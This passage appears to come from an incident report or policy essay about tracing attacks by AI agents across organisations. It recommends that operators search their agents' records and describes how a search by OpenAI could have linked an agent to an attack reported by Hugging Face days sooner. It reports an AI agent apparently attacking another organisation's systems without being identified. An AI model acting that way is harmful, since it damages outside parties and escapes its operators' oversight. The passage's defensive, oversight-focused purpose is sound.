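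These measures should help each company notice trouble on its own systems, but a company that is attacked may still be unable to tell whose agents are responsible. Operators can help by searching their agents' records whenever another organisation reports an attack by an unknown agent. When OpenAI later collected the first transcripts for the outside team, it included Hugging Face's web domain among its search terms. The same search on 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe, would probably have revealed the connection three days earlier.
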